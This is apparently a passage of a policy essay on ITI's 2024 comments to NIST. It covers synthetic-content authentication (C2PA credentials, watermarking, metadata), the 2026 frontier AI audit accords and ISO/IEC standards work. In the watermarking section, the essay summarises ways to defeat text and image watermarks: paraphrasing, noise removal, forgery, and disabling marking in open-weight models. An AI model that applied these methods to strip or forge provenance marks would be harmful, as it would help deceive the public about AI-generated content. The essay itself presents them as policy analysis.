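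There was reason to doubt that companies could refuse. In June 2026 the administration had effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the result as de facto licensing. ITI had worried in 2024 that a written duty would make voluntary guidance compulsory, but the pressure in 2026 came from officials' decisions, with no public text that a company could check.

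Private auditors are also about to get a larger role. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. There is no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

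Under the schedule, companies could hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives 31 January 2027 as the date for those standards. An audit also needn't involve red-teaming, since an auditor might confirm that a company followed its own procedures without trying to make a model fail.

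The shortage of qualified testers remains a concern, and part of the problem now is a lack of ways to tell which testers are good. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that OpenAI's June blueprint relied on private assessors that would have to be set up from scratch. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a loophole in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements.

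Others object to the arrangements being voluntary. Two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent, and that the government, not companies, should set safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would go some way towards this. It would require the largest developers to retain government-licensed verifiers, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Illinois already has a law requiring independent verification of developers' key disclosures, which OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* supports as part of a national model.

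ITI's position has changed since 2024. MeriTalk reported that its later AI Accountability Framework included testing frontier models before release as a baseline practice and asked organisations to keep records of their risk assessments. Smith's *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (2025) reports that ITI asked the White House in October 2025 for a single federal framework for AI. ITI has also asked NIST to add guidance on risk management and AI agents to a draft cybersecurity profile, according to Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks* (2026).

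On 7 December 2026, ITI (2026) announced a federal frontier AI safety framework, presenting it as the technology industry's proposal for a unified regulatory approach as a new Congress arrives. Proposing regulation is a clear change from ITI's wariness in 2024. But a federal law could still allow the flexibility ITI wanted for red-teaming if it required developers to test their models and let them choose how.

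## What did ITI propose for synthetic content and international standards?

ITI wanted the same flexibility in methods for synthetic content as for red-teaming. Courtney Lang told Federal News Network that other techniques should accompany watermarking, which many people in early 2024 were treating as the answer to AI fakes. She said ITI had encouraged NIST to catalogue all the techniques and then look for gaps.

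ITI began by saying that generative AI may make existing risks worse without creating new ones, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier request for a companion resource about risks unique to generative AI. The remark is the better starting point, because people faked photographs long before image generators existed. The main change is that almost anyone can now do it in seconds.

### The four techniques

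ITI took its list of techniques (provenance tracking, watermarking, metadata auditing and human authentication) from the authentication paper it published in December 2023. Mitchell (2024) reported in *Leading tech group offers guide for policymakers on authenticating AI-generated content* that the paper also stressed the importance of consensus standards. MeriTalk's Rascon reported that the paper advised policymakers not to mandate any one technique.

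Suppose somebody uses an image generator to make a realistic photograph of a long queue outside a bank, hoping to frighten customers into withdrawing their money. Provenance tracking would record where the picture came from and how it had changed. ITI's main example was Content Credentials, a system from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which companies, news organisations and others formed in 2021. It works roughly like this:

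1. The image generator writes a record stating that it made the picture, and when.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the picture.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key.
4. A newspaper's software later recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. It also checks that a trusted organisation issued the signer's certificate.
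5. Editing software can add its own signed record, so the file builds up a history.

Changing the picture means the hash no longer matches, and changing the record makes the signature fail. But anyone can delete the whole record, leaving a picture with no history. Social media platforms often do this when people share files, according to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024). Taking a screenshot has the same effect, because it creates a new file without the record. A signature also shows only who vouched for the record, so a camera could add a valid signature to a photograph of the fake queue on a computer screen.

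Watermarking puts a signal into the content itself, for example through tiny changes to an image's pixels, so it can survive when the record is lost. In one method for text, software uses a hidden rule to sort the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half, and nudges the model towards green. A 200-word text without the watermark would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above that average, so it almost certainly has the watermark. If another model paraphrases the text and the count falls to 110, the excess is only 1.4 standard deviations and could easily be chance.

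NIST described research in which repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for texts of about 225 words to 20%, though the rate fell less for longer texts. Researchers have also removed image watermarks by adding noise to a picture and then using software to remove the noise. They have forged some text watermarks by using their own model to write text that detectors attributed to a different model 80% of the time.

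Metadata auditing means checking the information stored with a file, such as timestamps, device details and editing history, for inconsistencies. It can catch careless forgers, but a forger could evade it by copying a real camera's details into a fake photograph.

In human authentication, a person checks whether AI made the content. ITI didn't explain who would do this or how. Experts at a meeting described by Tech Policy Press agreed that even the most advanced forensic methods are hard to use at scale because they take a lot of time and resources. The bank's customers might have withdrawn their money before an expert finished examining the photograph.

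### Combining them, and starting early

ITI concluded that a combination of techniques, chosen to suit the risk and the use, would work best. This makes sense for accidental losses. Suppose a credential survives ordinary sharing 60% of the time and a watermark survives 80% of the time. If the losses are unrelated, at least one survives 1 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 92% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply when a forger is trying to remove both, because the losses are then related.

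A watermark can also contain an identifier that links to a stored copy of the credential. ITI described Content Credentials as a combination of secure metadata and watermarking. This description went slightly beyond the specification, which didn't yet list a supported method for embedding such identifiers, as NIST noted in November 2024.

ITI also argued that authentication helps more people if it happens early in the chain from developer to user. If the image generator marks the queue photograph when creating it, every platform, newspaper and reader can check for the mark. A mark that a newspaper adds later can't help people who saw the picture elsewhere.

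But early marking depends on the developer keeping control of the software, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to NIST, someone who has the code that runs a model can usually switch off the watermarking without retraining the model. The forger in the example would have good reason to choose an open-weight model. These models are the hardest case for ITI's proposal, but ITI didn't discuss them, although the RFI had raised them.

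ITI suggested focusing first on photorealistic material that people might mistake for human work. This is a reasonable priority, but it leaves until later cloned voices, which fraudsters can use to trick somebody into approving a payment.

### Sexual images and NIST's report

The RFI also covered AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent, but ITI mentioned neither. Its four techniques would do little for the victims, since labeling an image as AI-generated doesn't undo the harm of making or sharing it.

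NIST gave these images their own chapter in AI 100-4. The chapter covered filtering them out of training data, blocking prompts and outputs, and testing models for the problem. It also discussed sharing hashes of confirmed images so that platforms can recognise copies when somebody uploads them.

NIST reached the same main conclusion as ITI, that no authentication technique is enough on its own, but was more cautious about how well the techniques work. It warned that researchers had not fully examined many of them and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. C2PA had mainly assessed its own system, and NIST suggested further analysis and red-teaming. NIST also covered software that looks for signs of AI in unmarked content. ITI left such software out of the list in its letter, although Rascon reported that ITI's full paper called for AI to play a role in detection.

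NIST's report was close to the catalogue Lang had asked for, but many others had wanted something similar. NIST's list of comments on the draft includes ones from Adobe, Intel, C2PA and the INCITS committee on AI, but none from ITI. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense published guidance on Content Credentials that referred readers to NIST's report for a fuller overview and called the credentials an "evolving technical standard".

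### What the law now requires

AI 100-4 is voluntary, but companies operating in the European Union now have binding duties. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties.

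A study for the European Commission (2026) reviewed metadata, cryptographic signatures, watermarks and fingerprinting as ways to comply. A company can therefore combine techniques, as ITI wanted, but it must use at least one.

Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, called mandatory labelling neither reasonable nor effective. A mandate wouldn't stop people who set out to deceive, because they would ignore it. But most people use mainstream tools and never try to remove a label, so a mandate could still help the public recognize much ordinary AI content.

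Lawmakers have gone beyond labels for sexual images. The European Commission announced that the AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, had taken effect on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

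### Why ITI wanted NIST's work in ISO/IEC

In the last part of the letter, ITI asked NIST to contribute its AI guidance to international standards and put more resources into the committees that write them. The most important of these committees was SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, which was created in 2017, according to ISO.

Experts in SC 42's working groups write a draft, and national standards bodies comment on it and vote, with one vote per country. At the main voting stage, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating countries in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. If 30 countries voted, eight opponents could stop it. Companies have no vote, but their employees can help write the draft and work out their country's position. Outside groups such as Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation can see documents and contribute,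 but they can't vote either.

ITI's main reason was cost, since nearly all its members operate globally and each new national framework gives them more to comply with. NIST had been dealing with this through crosswalks, which are tables that match the parts of one framework to the parts of another. If six countries each had their own framework, matching every framework to every other would take 15 crosswalks (6 × 5 / 2). If each country matched its framework to a single international standard instead, six would be enough, and a change to one framework would affect one crosswalk instead of five. If all six adopted the standard itself, they wouldn't need any. ITI pointed out that this would also save time for the limited number of US experts who do the work.

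ITI also wanted shared terms. Biden's order referred to "dual-use foundation models", the EU to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and the G7 to "advanced AI systems". SC 42 had published a standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022 and was amending it to cover generative AI.

Common definitions would help engineers and auditors, but they can't remove differences that lawmakers intended. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while Biden's order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have been above the EU threshold and below the US one, even if both governments had used the same definitions.

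### Two ISO standards and the missing thresholds

ITI recommended ISO/IEC 42001, a new standard for AI management systems, which are sets of policies, responsibilities and procedures. An auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, while NIST's AI RMF doesn't offer certification. Lang described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework an organisation could use to work out how to deal with problems such as bias.

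A certificate can assure a customer that a company has a proper process for managing risk, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

The letter also praised "ISO/IEC 42005:2023", a standard on assessing how an AI system might affect people and society. The number after the colon is the year of publication, but the first edition wasn't published until May 2025 (ISO, 2025), and NIST still listed the standard as a draft in June 2024. ITI had therefore recommended an unfinished document as if it were complete, an odd mistake for an association that houses the secretariat of the US advisory group. The error doesn't undermine the case for impact assessments, but companies that wanted to use the standard in February 2024 would have had to wait another 15 months.

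ITI called guidelines on risk thresholds "critical". It wanted them to help organisations decide how much risk to accept and judge the risk of a specific system, such as a frontier model, or a specific use. Its requests on audits and red-teaming depended on such guidelines, but it didn't propose any thresholds.

The finished impact assessment standard (ISO, 2025) helps a little, with a clause of about a page on setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The clause could help a bank decide that using AI for lending decisions needs closer review than using it to schedule meetings, but it is unlikely to settle how much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release.

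ITI asked NIST to highlight the visa delays that were keeping foreign experts away from standards meetings in the United States, and to help make visits easier. NIST doesn't issue visas, so it could only press other parts of the government.

### Objections to working through committees

Sheehan and Feldgoise wrote in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023) that developing a standard, which requires consensus, can take from eighteen months to three years or longer. NIST took only nine months from Biden's order to publish the final Generative AI Profile. ITI had warned that red-teaming guidance might quickly go out of date, and a slow standards process makes that more likely.

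This is a good argument against waiting for SC 42, but a weaker one against ITI's request that NIST write guidance and then contribute it. ITI's best example of a provenance standard, C2PA's, also came from outside SC 42. C2PA is an industry-led coalition that had a working specification within a few years of forming.

Another worry is that companies dominate the committees. ANSI's rules let any US-based organisation or government body, and any citizen or permanent resident, take part if they have a direct interest in the work. But ITI itself noted that attending meetings takes significant travel and time. A large technology company can manage that much more easily than a tenants' group worried about automated screening.

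The finished standards can also be expensive. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the 39 pages of ISO/IEC 42005, while NIST's guidance is free. If NIST puts its work into ISO standards, it should keep publishing its own version.

A list of members for a May 2024 meeting of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, includes China, Russia and Iran as well as the United States. Tom Temin of Federal News Network said China didn't care about transparency or ethical deployment, and asked Lang how the US could avoid aligning with it. Lang replied that standards bodies have rules, that many jurisdictions take part, and that almost every proposal changes along the way. Lang thought this process produced "the best of the best ideas".

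Decent evidence supported the first part of that answer. Sheehan and Feldgoise examined 15 submissions that US private-sector organisations had made to an earlier NIST inquiry about China. Only one described a case of undue influence, and two more raised the concern without describing a case. Abuses did occur, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings were told to vote for Huawei's proposal. But Sheehan and Feldgoise concluded that such attempts were rare and mostly failed, though they called this tentative and noted that companies might have feared retaliation for speaking up.

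Lang's claim about the best ideas is less convincing. The process makes it hard for China to impose a text, but a committee may still weaken a proposal, especially if several countries dislike a strong transparency requirement.

Sheehan and Feldgoise were also reassured that companies can ignore a bad voluntary standard. That protection is weaker for AI in Europe. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopt some ISO/IEC standards and are also writing standards to support the AI Act. If the EU formally recognises a standard for that purpose, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A weak international standard could therefore have legal effects if CEN or CENELEC adopted it and the EU recognised it.

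China's effort has continued. SESEC (2026) described a Chinese meeting where more than 30 standards leaders and experts from research institutes and companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, discussed international AI standards with government officials, and Huawei reported on progress in SC 42. The advocacy group Encode is more worried than Lang about Chinese influence, but it also wants better funding for NIST and more work with other countries. Leaving the committees would only give American experts less say over the drafts.

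### NIST's plan and its later work

NIST responded in July 2024 with *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5), which drew on more than 65 comments about standards. The plan supported ITI's general position that the private sector should lead and that international standards, where available, are preferable to national ones. It also proposed including companies in existing technology talks between governments, much as ITI had suggested.

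NIST sorted possible standards by how ready they were. It put terminology and some testing methods in the most urgent group, though it thought red-teaming protocols might need more research first. For synthetic content, it said metadata might be ready for standards but watermarking needed further study. It agreed with ITI that organisations needed better ways to decide how much risk to accept, and said this would take more foundational work.

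ITI and NIST differed on timing. ITI wanted more standards against which auditors could check specific requirements. NIST placed this work in a later group because standards must exist before anyone can check compliance with them. NIST also agreed that consensus standards were more efficient and durable than crosswalks, but warned that they typically took much longer to produce. It expected crosswalks to remain useful in the meantime.

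NIST put more weight on who takes part, and wanted civil society, smaller firms and poorer countries involved. It recommended training, translation and funding, but its priority actions for the US government didn't include visas. NIST also found that only three of SC 42's 28 published projects focused on measurement, and that none covered how to monitor the effects of deployed AI systems on society. More industry engineers might help with measurement, but monitoring those effects also needs people who study or experience them.

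The plan outlasted the order that required it. In March 2025, ANSI (2025) urged the new administration to prioritise standards led by the private sector and to continuously support the experts who write them. NIST reissued the plan that April, and *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes the changes as minor editorial updates.

NIST also began a "zero drafts" pilot in 2025, in which it gathers public comments, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. This is close to what ITI had requested. It might shorten the early stages of standards development, but the standards committee still has to reach agreement. NIST has continued to publish its own guidance, including the November 2026 draft on measuring uplift.
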